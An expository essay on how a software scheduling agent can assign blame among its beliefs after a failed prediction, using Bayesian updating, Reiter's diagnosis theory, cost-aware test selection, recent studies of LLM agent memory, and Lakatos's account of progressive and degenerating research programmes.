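*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses this formula to explain why people's beliefs often survive contrary evidence. A belief loses more probability when the agent is confident in its other beliefs, and less when the agent is confident in the belief itself. If P(a | h) is 0.9, a belief with a prior of 0.9 falls to 0.47, and one with a prior of 0.5 falls to 0.09. Gershman stresses that someone who keeps a strong belief in this way is not necessarily biased, because the result follows from the laws of probability.

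### The late report

All four beliefs are true with probability 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.5865, so the agent should have expected the prediction to fail 41% of the time. For F, the other three beliefs are all true with probability 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.8379. The formula then gives

P(F | failure) = 0.70 × (1 − 0.8379) / 0.4135 = 0.274

| Belief | Before | After | Doubt before | Doubt after |
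|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.98 | 0.952 | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| T | 0.90 | 0.758 | 0.10 | 0.242 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.274 | 0.30 | 0.726 |
| L | 0.95 | 0.879 | 0.05 | 0.121 |

The agent can get the same result more quickly by dividing its doubt about each belief by 0.4135, the probability of failure. This works because any false belief guarantees failure in this example. Every doubt becomes about 2.4 times as large, whereas uniform decrement raises small doubts by a larger factor than big ones. The new doubts add up to 1.14, so the agent correctly expects slightly more than one false belief.

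The agent can also compare complete explanations. There is a 61% chance that only F is false, 16% that only T is, 7% that only L is, 3% that only J is, and 13% that two or more are. So F is the most likely to be false, but there is still a 39% chance that at least one of J, T and L is false.

### Failures with no false belief behind them

So far, we have assumed that the prediction fails only if at least one of the four beliefs is false. Suppose it also fails 10% of the time when all four are true, for example because another job is using the server. The probability of failure rises to 0.4135 + 0.10 × 0.5865 = 0.4721. Dividing each doubt by this number and subtracting the result from 1 gives new probabilities of 0.958 for J, 0.788 for T, 0.365 for F and 0.894 for L. There is now a 12% chance that all four beliefs were true and something else caused the failure.

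The agent would get the same numbers by adding a fifth belief, "nothing else interfered", with a prior of 0.90. The more often predictions fail for unlisted reasons, the less the agent learns from each failure about the listed beliefs. If half of predictions failed even when all four beliefs were true, F would fall only to 0.576.

The agent may also be unsure whether the prediction failed, because it could have misread the log. *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science* (Hartmann, 2024) describes Jeffrey conditionalization, the usual method for uncertain evidence. The agent takes a weighted average of what it would believe after a failure and after a success. In the simple case without interference, a success would prove all four beliefs true. If the agent is 95% sure that the log has no entry, the probability of F becomes 0.95 × 0.274 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.31.

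### Beliefs that go wrong together

Strevens's formula uses P(a | h) rather than P(a), so it also works for beliefs that aren't independent. Dependence can change the answer considerably. The table keeps the four confidences the same and changes only how the errors coincide.

| | Independent | J, T and L false only when F is also false | No two false at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 0.413 | 0.300 | 0.470 |
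| J after failure | 0.952 | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| T after failure | 0.758 | 0.667 | 0.787 |
| F after failure | 0.274 | 0 | 0.362 |
| L after failure | 0.879 | 0.833 | 0.894 |

In the middle column, one network fault might delay the file and sometimes disrupt the clock or log as well. Every failure then involves a late file, so F falls to 0. The agent can't work out from the confidences alone which column applies.

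Keeping track of these connections can require a huge number of probabilities. If the beliefs are independent, the agent needs only one probability for each, but otherwise it needs one for nearly every combination of true and false, which means 15 for four beliefs, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. A Bayesian network needs fewer because it stores only the direct connections, such as a link from "someone is working on the server" to both T and L. But exact calculation in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and no known method is fast for every large network.

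Beliefs that were independent before a failure become connected after it. The probability of T is now 0.38 if the file was on time and 0.90 if it was late. An agent that stores only the four new confidences loses this connection. Multiplying those confidences would give a 17% chance that all four beliefs had been true, even though the failure showed that at least one of them was false.

### The acceleration of the moon

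The philosopher Jon Dorling first showed in 1979 how unequally the blame for a failed prediction can fall. His example was the moon, which appeared to be gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated the effect from Newton's theory and got the observed value, which astronomers took as a triumph for the theory. The astronomer Adams later found a mathematical mistake in Laplace's work. The corrected calculation no longer matched the observations, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment for the theory. They blamed the assumption that tidal friction and similar disturbances were too weak to matter.

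Dorling tried to estimate what a typical astronomer of the time believed. He assigned a prior of 0.9 to N, the relevant part of Newton's theory, and 0.6 to S, the assumption that the disturbances are small. He treated the two as independent.

| Combination | Prior | Chance of the observed acceleration | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| N and S both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| N true, S false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.897 |
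| N false, S true | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.003 |
| N and S both false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.100 |

We get the last column by multiplying each prior by the chance next to it and dividing by the total. The probability of N falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability of S falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

The 1/20 is the chance that an unknown disturbance would produce an acceleration of the right size and direction. The 1/1,000 is 1/20 multiplied by 1/50, because Dorling thought that only about 2% of an astronomer's confidence in rival theories would go to theories that predicted such an acceleration at all. Dorling (1982) pointed out in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that the 1/20 cancels out, so the 1/50 protects N from blame and the precision of the measurement makes no difference.

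Dorling had expected the unequal priors to matter more than they do. If we swap them, so that N starts at 0.6 and S at 0.9, N falls to 0.56 and S to 0.067. S still takes nearly all the blame, even though it started out more probable. Dorling concluded that the priors matter less than how well the alternatives to each belief explain what happened. He contrasts this case with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline. Most rival theories predicted a rise, so the failure seriously damaged Marx's theory.

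Strevens's formula gives different results for the moon because it treats the observation as equally likely under every combination except the one the observation rules out. With Dorling's priors, the probability of N falls to 0.78 and that of S to 0.13. With the priors swapped, N falls to 0.13 and S to 0.78, so the formula assigns the blame to Newton's theory where Dorling's calculation assigns it to the disturbances.

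### What else a failure can show

Strevens designed his formula partly because, he argued, the standard Bayesian solution, which follows Dorling, begs the question against anyone who thinks that Duhem's problem can't be solved. His formula doesn't require estimating how well each combination explains the observation, but it works only if the failure affects h solely by showing that h and a are not both true.

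Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this requirement is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. An observation usually contains more information than "the prediction was wrong". Strevens replied that his formula was meant to measure only the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the combination of h and a. Gershman mentions the same limitation but thinks cases where it matters are probably rare.

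They seem common for a software agent, because logs usually contain details. Suppose the log later shows that the report came exactly one hour late. The chance of a delay of exactly an hour might be 80% if the clock is set to the wrong time zone, but 5% for a failure in which the clock was right. T then falls to 0.16 and F only to 0.61. The formula without this detail gave 0.758 for T and 0.274 for F, so the detail makes T the less probable belief instead of F.

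A failed prediction can even make a belief more probable, which is impossible under Strevens's formula. In one of Dorling's examples, the Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could explain why. But a result that close would have been extremely unlikely without such currents, so physicists took the experiment as support for the idea. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

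Strevens's reply is a fair defence of the formula, which is enough if the agent knows only that the report was late. If the agent knows more, it should also estimate how likely the other details are under each explanation, as Dorling did.

### Do the priors do all the work?

The philosopher Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, argues that Bayesians haven't solved Duhem's problem. She calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem", in which someone who already knows which belief scientists blamed looks for probabilities that give the same answer. If scientists held the same degrees of belief with the theory and the assumption swapped, they would blame the theory instead. She concludes that Duhem's problem "just returns" as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

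Dorling's result is sturdier than this suggests, since swapping only the priors still leaves most of the blame on S. But Mayo's reversal swaps all of the numbers, including the 1/50, and that shifts the blame. The 1/50 is also hard to justify, because it is an estimate of how well every possible rival to Newton's theory would explain the moon, including theories nobody had thought of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, thought that estimating such a number would require predicting the future history of science.

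The scheduling agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it is overconfident about the supplier and sets F at 0.95 instead of 0.70. After the failure, F falls only to 0.755, but T falls to 0.51. T now looks most likely to be false because of a mistake about F, and an agent that acted on this might change a correct clock setting.

Mayo also objects to the 0.003 itself, because a lack of good evidence that the disturbances were small is not good evidence that they were large. She thinks the moon's acceleration alone showed at most that astronomers could not rule out a disturbance, which was reason enough not to blame Newton's theory. They would have needed separate evidence of tidal friction to blame it.

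*Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo, 1997) argues that scientists get this evidence by testing an auxiliary belief in a way that doesn't depend on their opinion of the main theory. Mayo's example in the 1996 chapter is a set of photographs from the 1919 solar eclipse that disagreed with Einstein's prediction. Arthur Eddington, who believed Einstein, blamed a distorted mirror. The case for blaming the mirror rested on an analysis of the data, not on Eddington's belief, which persuaded nobody and if anything made Newton's supporters more suspicious.

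Some Bayesians concede part of this. Dorling acknowledged that his solution depends on adopting a Bayesian view of rationality, and John Earman, whom Mayo also cites, called it a "highly qualified success". A stricter defender could reply that every method needs assumptions and probabilities at least make them explicit.

Mayo's objection seems strong for Newton's theory, but weaker for beliefs about events that repeat. If the file arrived by 3:00 on 70 of the last 100 days, 0.70 is more than an opinion, because anyone can check it against the record. The probability of T is harder to check, because the agent has no count of how many similar servers ran on UTC. Mayo also seems right that a posterior is a poor substitute for a test, so F's new probability of 0.274 is mainly a reason to find out when the file arrived.

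### What numbers add to a ranking, and what they demand

A high prior protects a belief much as a high rank in an entrenchment ordering does. Gershman expects central beliefs to be more entrenched because they usually have more evidence behind them, so auxiliary beliefs will get most of the blame. But probabilities have an advantage over rankings when many small doubts add up.

Suppose a prediction depends on F, which has probability 0.70, and on thirty other independent beliefs, each with probability 0.98. F has the lowest rank, so an agent using the ordering would give up F and conclude that the file was late. A Bayesian agent would lower the probability of F only to 0.51, and would raise the probability that at least one of the other thirty is false to 74%. F is still more likely to be false than any other single belief, but it is slightly more likely to be true than false.

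No failure can change a prior of exactly 1. If the agent gives T that prior, its doubt about T is zero, and dividing zero by the probability of failure still gives zero. An agent should therefore not give a probability of 1 to any belief it might need to correct.

Using probabilities also requires more of the agent. Hartmann describes two kinds of argument for using them. An agent whose confidences break the laws of probability can lose money on a set of bets, and its confidences will be less accurate than they could be. He notes that the arguments for conditionalization are more controversial. A standard Bayesian agent also needs a prior for everything it might learn, including things it has never considered.

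For example, an administrator might mention that another team has started running a backup at 2:00 every night. If the scheduling agent has never considered such a backup, it has no probability to update. It could count the news as part of "something else interfered", but that entry has no probability for this particular backup or its effect on J. An AGM agent doesn't need a probability to add the news. Hartmann, who generally defends the Bayesian approach, regards this as an open challenge. In practice, the agent could add the backup to its list, estimate its effect and recalculate, but Bayes' theorem doesn't supply the estimate.

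### Where an agent's probabilities come from

The simplest source of the prior probabilities is a count of past cases, but the agent must then distinguish the probability that today's file was on time, which is 0.274, from the share of days on which files are on time. If the agent's 0.70 came from 70 days out of 100, today counts as about 0.27 of an on-time day, and the share becomes 70.27/101, or 0.696. An agent that stored 0.274 as its forecast for tomorrow would be far too pessimistic. However, the agent should carry forward most of its new doubt about T, because a clock that is wrong today will probably still be wrong tomorrow.

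Most stored beliefs don't have a count. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to estimate the chance that a stored memory is wrong. The program, AMV-Guard, uses the memory's age, source, consistency with other memories, and position in the network of linked memories, as well as signals from the language model, including its confidence. A statistical model learns from examples how to combine these features into a probability, and a further step adjusts that probability to match how often such memories turned out to be wrong.

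The experimenters tested the system with three language models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on simulated tasks such as sending a message to a stored phone number. Before each task, they could secretly change the facts that the agent remembered. Adjusting the raw confidence reduced the calibration error, the average gap between estimated and actual error rates, from 0.319 to 0.082. The Brier score, the average squared error of the estimates, fell from 0.319 to 0.209.

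Most of the improvement may come from learning how common errors are overall, and only a little from telling good memories from bad ones. The two raw scores are identical, which would happen if the raw confidence was 100% for every memory and 31.9% of the memories were wrong. In that case, giving every memory the same 31.9% chance of error would produce a Brier score of about 0.217. An agent would also need to relearn these rates in its own surroundings, because the experimenters chose how often facts changed in the simulation.

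Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their program only approximates connections between beliefs. When an action depends on several memories jointly, the program treats them as sharing a single source of error. It can't represent two separate groups of connected memories behind the same action.

An alternative is to let a language model estimate the probabilities and update them itself. Ilanyan and Jain tested this in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, using two-player poker, where the correct Bayesian probabilities can be calculated. They tested only one model, Llama-3.1-70B, and compared 1,084 of its stated beliefs about the opponent's cards with two calculations, one using only the visible cards and the other also using the opponent's actions.

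The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions. It gave weak, "trash" hands a 17% probability, when the correct figure was 66%. It changed its beliefs as the game went on, but the changes were three to six times too large and barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). A model that changes its beliefs by roughly the same amount regardless of the evidence is close to using fixed steps, even if it describes its reasoning in terms of probability.

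Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better. For an agent built on a weaker model, a conventional program could calculate how much each belief should change given the model's priors, but it could not correct those priors. If the model's estimate for late files were as far off as its estimate for weak hands, the program would blame the wrong belief even though its arithmetic was correct.

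## Testing candidate beliefs before changing them

Dividing the blame by probability still left a 0.274 chance that F is true and the file was on time. The agent can compare the failure with others, or check some of the beliefs directly, before editing its memory.

### What two failures have in common

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, worked out how to find the faulty parts of a system from a description of how it should behave and an observation that conflicts with the description. His examples are mostly electronic circuits, but the theory also works if we read "belief" for "component" and "false" for "faulty". It uses three definitions:

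- A conflict set is a set of beliefs that can't all be true, given what the agent has observed.
- A hitting set contains at least one belief from every conflict set. It is minimal if removing any belief from it would leave some conflict set without a member.
- A diagnosis is a minimal set of beliefs that the agent can take to be false, while taking all the others to be true, without contradicting its observations.

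Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. Every conflict set contains at least one false belief, so a diagnosis that included none of a set's beliefs would wrongly treat them all as true.

The late report gives one conflict set, {J, T, F, L}, so there are four diagnoses with a single false belief. Suppose a second prediction fails the same evening. The server starts a backup at 6:30 by its own clock, and the agent expects it to finish by 7:00. The agent watches the backup directly, so it doesn't need the log, and the backup doesn't use the input file. The prediction therefore depends only on T and on B, the belief that the backup takes under half an hour (confidence 0.95), which makes the second conflict set {T, B}.

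There are now four diagnoses: {T}, {J, B}, {F, B} and {L, B}. Reiter's algorithm finds them by building a tree. It can start with {T, B} and try each member. Blaming T explains both failures, so {T} is a diagnosis. Blaming B leaves the late report unexplained, so the algorithm tries adding each of J, T, F and L to B, and discards {B, T} because T is enough alone. It finds the smallest diagnoses first, so an agent with many beliefs can stop before it reaches diagnoses with four or five beliefs.

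T is the only belief in both conflict sets, so it is the only one that could explain both failures alone. If B is independent of the other beliefs, the probabilities shift a long way:

| Belief | After the late report | After both failures |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| T | 0.758 | 0.136 |
| F | 0.274 | 0.624 |
| L | 0.879 | 0.937 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.821 |

After the first failure, F was the belief most likely to be false. It is now more likely true than false, even though nobody has looked at the file. This reasoning works only if T was true at both times or false at both times. If an administrator changed the clock between the two predictions, the agent should treat "the clock was right at 6:00" and "the clock was right at 6:30" as different beliefs, and the conflict sets would no longer overlap.

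A check can rule out diagnoses, but it can also create new ones. Suppose the agent looks up the file and finds that it was late. This rules out the three diagnoses in which F is true and leaves {F, B}. But the late file doesn't explain the backup, so {F, T} becomes a new diagnosis. Reiter proved that any such new diagnosis is a rejected one with more beliefs added, provided that every old diagnosis predicted either the check's result or its opposite. There is still a 69% chance that T is false, so the agent would be wrong to stop looking just because it had found that the file was late.

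### Choosing the most informative check

Reiter left open how to choose the next measurement. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that chooses measurements for circuits. It starts with the probability that each component is faulty, assumes that components fail independently, and uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each possible explanation. It then picks the measurement that will, on average, leave the least uncertainty about which explanation is right.

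They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the explanations have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

After the late report alone, the 15 remaining combinations of true and false have an entropy of 1.93 bits. Suppose the agent can check F with perfect accuracy. If F is false (73% likely), 0.90 bits of uncertainty remain. If F is true (27%), 1.59 bits remain. The weighted average is 1.09 bits, so the agent should expect the check to remove about 0.85 bits.

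If a check is perfect, the expected reduction in uncertainty equals the agent's uncertainty about the answer before the check, which is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for a belief with probability p.

| Belief checked | Chance that it is false | Expected reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.726 | 0.85 |
| T | 0.242 | 0.80 |
| L | 0.121 | 0.53 |
| J | 0.048 | 0.28 |

F, the belief about the file, is three times as likely to be false as T, the belief about the clock, but checking T is nearly as informative as checking F. A check is most informative when the agent is least sure of the result, and the agent is almost as unsure about the clock as about the file. Querying a time server may take a second, while finding out when the file arrived may mean writing to the supplier, so the agent could reasonably check the clock first.

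De Kleer and Williams look only one measurement ahead, because finding the best full sequence would take too much computation. They suggest stopping when one explanation reaches a threshold such as 90%, or higher if a mistake would have serious consequences. In one of their examples, after three measurements on a circuit, the program assigned a 94% probability to the explanation that only one particular adder was broken. Two more measurements showed that a multiplier and a different adder were certainly broken, and the probability that the first adder was faulty fell to about 1%. An agent that stopped at 90% would have replaced a working part, although De Kleer and Williams had chosen an unusual pair of faults that partly cancelled out.

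The method also depends on good probabilities. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) warns that choosing medical tests by entropy can favour tests that preserve a confident belief, even a wrong one. If a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 10%, a test that might raise it to 50% would leave the doctor less certain, so it can look worse than a test that changes nothing. The paper proposes scoring each test by how far it is likely to move the belief in either direction, which worked better across its datasets. The two scores have the same average when the probabilities are exactly Bayesian, so the problem arises only when the estimated probabilities are inconsistent with each other, which is likely when a language model supplies them.

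### Restoring the beliefs that were not to blame

After a check, the agent should recalculate its confidence in the beliefs it didn't check. The table shows the recalculated values after a perfect check of the file or the clock, when the late report is the only other evidence.

| Belief | After the failure | File was late | File was on time | Clock is wrong | Clock is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
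| J | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| T | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| L | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

If the file was late, the agent's confidence in J, T and L returns exactly to its level before the failure. The failure was the agent's only reason to doubt them, and the late file explains it completely. If the file was on time, the failure must be due to J, T or L, and T becomes more likely false than true.

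Uniform decrement can't do this. After a cut of 0.10, J, T and L are at 0.88, 0.80 and 0.85, and they stay there even after the agent learns that the file was late. If each success adds 0.02, as in the earlier example, each belief needs five successful predictions to recover from a failure it didn't cause. A designer could add a step that reverses the cut, but the agent would then need to record which failure caused each cut.

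A Bayesian agent needs a record too, because it can't tell from the four new confidences alone that a late file should raise T back to 0.90. It should keep the original numbers and the conflict set until it has explained the failure.

The full return to 0.90 also relies on our assumption that any false belief is enough to make the prediction fail. If the file was only ten minutes late, the agent should keep suspecting the other beliefs. Before it restores them, it should work out whether the fault it found could have caused the failure.

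### When checks have a cost

De Kleer and Williams assume that every measurement costs the same. Breese and Heckerman (1996) drop this assumption in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, where they aim to repair a device as cheaply as possible. They start with the case where exactly one component is faulty. If pᵢ is the probability that component i is faulty and Cᵢ is the cost of inspecting it, inspecting components in descending order of pᵢ/Cᵢ minimizes the expected cost. They prove this by comparing the expected cost of a plan before and after swapping two neighbouring steps.

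If exactly one of the four beliefs is false, it is F with probability 0.70 and T with probability 0.18. Suppose that checking the clock takes one minute and checking the file takes three. Dividing each probability by the checking time gives 0.18 for the clock and 0.23 for the file, so the agent should check the file first. These two checks then take 3.3 minutes on average, against 3.5 if it starts with the clock. Dividing the expected information by the checking time gives the opposite order, with 0.80 bits per minute for the clock and 0.28 for the file. The clock is probably right, and confirming this removes a lot of uncertainty, but the agent still has to find the false belief. If the file check took five minutes, the clock would come first under both methods.

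An agent can also ask whether a check would change what it does next. Suppose it edits a belief only when it is at least 80% sure the belief is false. After the failure, no belief qualifies, since F is only 73% likely to be false. Checking the clock would change that whatever the result. If the clock is wrong, the agent can correct T, and if the clock is right, the probability that the file was late rises to 86%. But if the colleague has already gone home and the agent will rebuild the whole schedule tomorrow, neither check is worth making.

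*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) tests this approach on 24 simulated devices. Each device has two stages, and a hidden rule determines which settings each stage accepts. The controller starts with a wrong version of every rule, and several corrections fit what it has seen so far. For each task, it can try a route through the device, take a penalty to run a test, or take an 8-unit penalty to use a backup that always works.

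The language model GPT-6 Astra proposed one correction for each of the 48 rules and got 16 completely right. Over 1,536 separate tasks, a controller that relied only on these corrections used 9,227 units. A second controller gave them half the weight, divided the rest among all the corrections that fitted, and used 9,030 units. Its total fell to 8,323 when it could also run tests at 0.25 units each, which it did only when they were likely to save more units than they used. At 1 unit per test, testing saved almost nothing, and at 4 units the controller ran no tests.

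Hwang and Won then added the cost of resetting the device and setting it up for each test. The controller that weighed costs against savings stopped testing. Another controller chose tests by information per unit of cost, without checking whether the savings would exceed the cost. Its total cost was 13,673 units, compared with 12,288 for using the backup every time.

Tests were more worthwhile when the controller worked on the same device repeatedly and kept what it learned. Over 64 tasks per device, up to four tests lowered the total from 8,500 to 8,069, and after 20 tasks they had saved as much as they added. The total fell on 11 devices and rose on 13. A controller that gave every fitting correction equal weight had a lower total, 7,960, without any tests. It used the backup less often, so it got more results from ordinary work and used them to correct more of its mistakes.

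These are small artificial devices, but the results suggest that an agent should check beliefs in proportion to how often it will use them. The scheduling agent uses T for every job, so one clock check can prevent many later errors. Checking J helps with only one job, and the agent will learn about J anyway the next time that job runs.

### Comparing an agent with and without a memory

An agent can check its clock against a time server, but many of its stored beliefs, such as the advice to "confirm the order before changing the address", have no such source to check against. The agent can test a belief like this by comparing what it does with and without it.

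Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, did this with an agent that predicts share prices. The agent, a language model, sees a chart of the last 20 days for one of five large American companies and predicts whether the price will rise or fall over the next five days. It learned written rules from data for 2013 to 2016, and the researchers then tested it on data for 2017. During learning, a second language model acted as a critic. Given the actual price movement, it compared the agent's reasoning with and without the rules and judged which rules had helped or hurt. The system logged each judgement under the rule it concerned. It withdrew rules that kept doing harm, but kept them and their logs so it could restore them if conditions changed.

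| Method | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| No stored rules | 51.2% |
| All rules, never reviewed | 46.3% |
| Rules scored and rewritten, without logs | 51.1% |
| Full review of rules | 56.5% |

The agent performed worse with the unreviewed rules than with no memory. The reviewed rules improved its performance by 5.3 percentage points, and the average return per trade rose from 0.16% to 0.33%.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the comparison. The full system also kept logs, withdrew rules, and wrote guidance on which rules to apply and when to make no prediction, and Cui and colleagues didn't test these parts separately. They also warn that they studied a single field in a mostly rising market, where rules that favored predicting rises could look better than they were. The system compared using all the active rules with using none, so the critic still had to judge which rule made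 the difference.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, isolate one memory at a time. They save the state of a simulated household in the middle of a task and run the agent's next step twice from that state, changing only whether the memory is in the prompt. If S is the set of other memories in the prompt and V is the expected result, the value of memory m is

V(S with m) − V(S)

When two memories contain the same fact, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both can seem useless even if the fact matters. Guo and colleagues therefore vary S, the set of other memories in the prompt, from empty to almost as large as the prompt allows. Some of these sets leave out the duplicate, which shows what a memory contributes without it. Simsek's counters don't provide this comparison when an agent always retrieves the two memories together.

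In 86.9% of 1,041 such comparisons, the memory made no measurable difference. The average value was 0.176 just after a failed action and 0.029 at other times. A memory's value had almost no correlation (−0.011) with how closely its meaning matched the situation. An agent that downgraded every memory in the prompt after a failure would therefore mostly downgrade memories that had no effect on that step.

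The true share with no effect is probably smaller, because the scoring was coarse. A step scored 1 if it completed the task, −1 if it was invalid or repeated a failed action, and 0 otherwise. A memory that led the agent to a better cupboard, and to success five steps later, would score 0. Guo and colleagues also ran each pair only once, although they found that repeating the same tasks could change the overall success rate by up to 3 percentage points either way.

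Running every step twice would take too much computation in normal use, so the researchers trained a small statistical model to predict a memory's value from information available before the step. Its predictions correlated with the measured values at only 0.22, but using them to choose memories raised the success rate on 134 new household tasks to 86.6%, compared with 65.7% for an ordinary keyword search.

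These comparisons measure whether a memory is useful, not whether it is true. A note about the clock makes no difference in a step that doesn't involve the time, whether the note is correct or wrong. So a value of zero is a reason to leave an item out of the prompt, but not to lower the agent's confidence in it. A direct check is better for beliefs about plain facts, such as the server's time zone.

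### What a check depends on

A check also relies on beliefs. To find out when the file arrived, the agent might read its timestamp, but if the server wrote the timestamp, the agent has to trust the server's clock. If that clock runs an hour slow, a file that arrived at 3:50 is stamped 2:50, and the agent would clear F by mistake. The agent should first compare the clock with an outside source, or ask the supplier when the file went out, because neither of these checks relies on a belief under suspicion.

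Unreliable checks also provide less information. If the check of F gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the information it is expected to provide falls from 0.85 bits to 0.43, and a reliable clock check is then the better choice even if it takes as much effort.

Some checks come too late to detect the fault. If the clock was wrong at 6:00 and corrected itself at 6:20, a query at 6:30 will show nothing wrong. De Kleer and Williams exclude faults that come and go, because they assume that a faulty part behaves the same way throughout and that measuring it doesn't change it. The agent can rerun its own calculation with different beliefs, but it can't rerun the morning's events. Guo and colleagues could run each step twice only because their household was a simulation.

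Breese and Heckerman test a part by replacing it when nobody can inspect it directly. It is hard to see whether a printer driver is corrupt, but easy to reinstall it and print a page. The scheduling agent could likewise use a different estimate for one job and see whether the prediction improves. It should mark the change as a trial, because a single success might have another cause. Breese and Heckerman also point out that a repair can make earlier observations out of date. If the agent gets the clock reset, yesterday's late report is no longer evidence about today's clock.

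Other checks would use more resources than they would save by preventing a mistake. For example, the agent could test J by rerunning the job under controlled conditions, but this would occupy the server for up to two hours and remove only 0.28 bits of uncertainty on average.

The agent should suspend judgement when no belief is improbable enough to justify an edit and every remaining check would take more effort than it is likely to save. It should also do so when the only available checks rely on the beliefs being tested. It can still act in the meantime, for example by warning the colleague that tomorrow's report may be late. It should leave the four entries as they are and store the failure next to them, with the conflict set {J, T, F, L}, the time, and any details from the log. If the backup then fails as well, the agent can combine the two conflict sets and infer that T is probably the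 false belief. If it had deleted F after the late report, it would have lost a belief that was probably true.

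## How a protected belief can stay false

An agent that suspends judgement after one failed prediction can still go wrong over many if it always ends up blaming something other than one particular belief. If that belief is false, the agent is shielding it. Each decision can look sensible on its own, so the mistake is easier to see across a series of failures.

### Two rescues of Newton's theory

Urbain Le Verrier twice protected Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune to explain the orbit of Uranus and Vulcan to explain Mercury's. Krajnović, in *The contrivance of Neptune*, describes the search for Neptune in Berlin. Johann Galle read out the positions of stars at the telescope while Heinrich d'Arrest checked them against a new chart of the region Le Verrier had indicated. A planet would appear as a point of light missing from the chart, so the search could easily have failed.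 They found Neptune, and Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, mention the discovery's reputation as the "zenith of Newtonian mechanics".

Le Verrier announced the discovery of Vulcan to the Académie des Sciences in Paris on 2 January 1860. *Urbain Le Verrier and the hypothetical Planet Vulcan* (Tietz, 2019) reports that Le Verrier had no reliable observation of the planet but remained convinced until his death. Gershman points out that many other astronomers also reported seeing Vulcan, which gave the excuse some apparent support.

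In 1860 the second rescue probably looked better than the first had, because the method had just worked. An agent that trusted whichever kind of explanation had worked before would have made the same mistake.

### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory during the decades when they couldn't explain Mercury's orbit, although the theory turned out to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives another of his examples, in which the protected belief was true. If the Earth orbits the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but the shift was too small for anyone to measure until 1838. Astronomers who dropped a central belief after some fixed number of failures would have dropped this one.

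Lakatos used the term "research programme" for a series of theories that share central beliefs. He called these beliefs the hard core and the auxiliary beliefs around them the protective belt. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the hard core and change something in the belt. This resembles an entrenchment ordering in which the hard core always ranks highest. The programme also includes guidance on what to change. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that a Newtonian who sees a planet off course will check hundreds of assumptions, including those about how the atmosphere bends light, and may even invent an unknown planet.

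Lakatos separated good rescues from bad ones by two conditions. Each change should predict something that neither the earlier version nor any rival theory predicted, and some of these new predictions should come true. He called a programme progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. The Neptune hypothesis met both, while the Vulcan hypothesis met only the first, because astronomers found nothing where it predicted a planet. His main example of degeneration was Marxism, whose supporters, he said, explained each failed prediction with a hypothesis "cooked up after the event".

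The scheduling agent can apply this test to its own explanations. If it blames a late report on a late file, then other jobs that wait for the same file should have started late too. The agent can write down this prediction before it checks those jobs. "Something must have gone wrong this morning" implies nothing else that the agent could check, so it fails the first condition.

Lakatos later accepted a change to the test from his co-author Elie Zahar. Under the original test, general relativity got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the problem for decades. With Zahar's change, a known fact can count as new if no rival predicts it and nobody designed the hard core to explain it. By the same reasoning, an agent can test an explanation against old log entries if it did not use those entries to form it.

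### The objection from hindsight

A degenerating programme can recover, so the test may become conclusive only when it is too late to be useful. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain.

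Lakatos accepted that his method offers no "instant rationality". He thought scientists could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as they kept its record public. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend replied with a dilemma. If the method requires scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered. If it only grades programmes without requiring any action, it hardly differs from a rule that anything goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer in Lakatos's writings and regards the problem as open.

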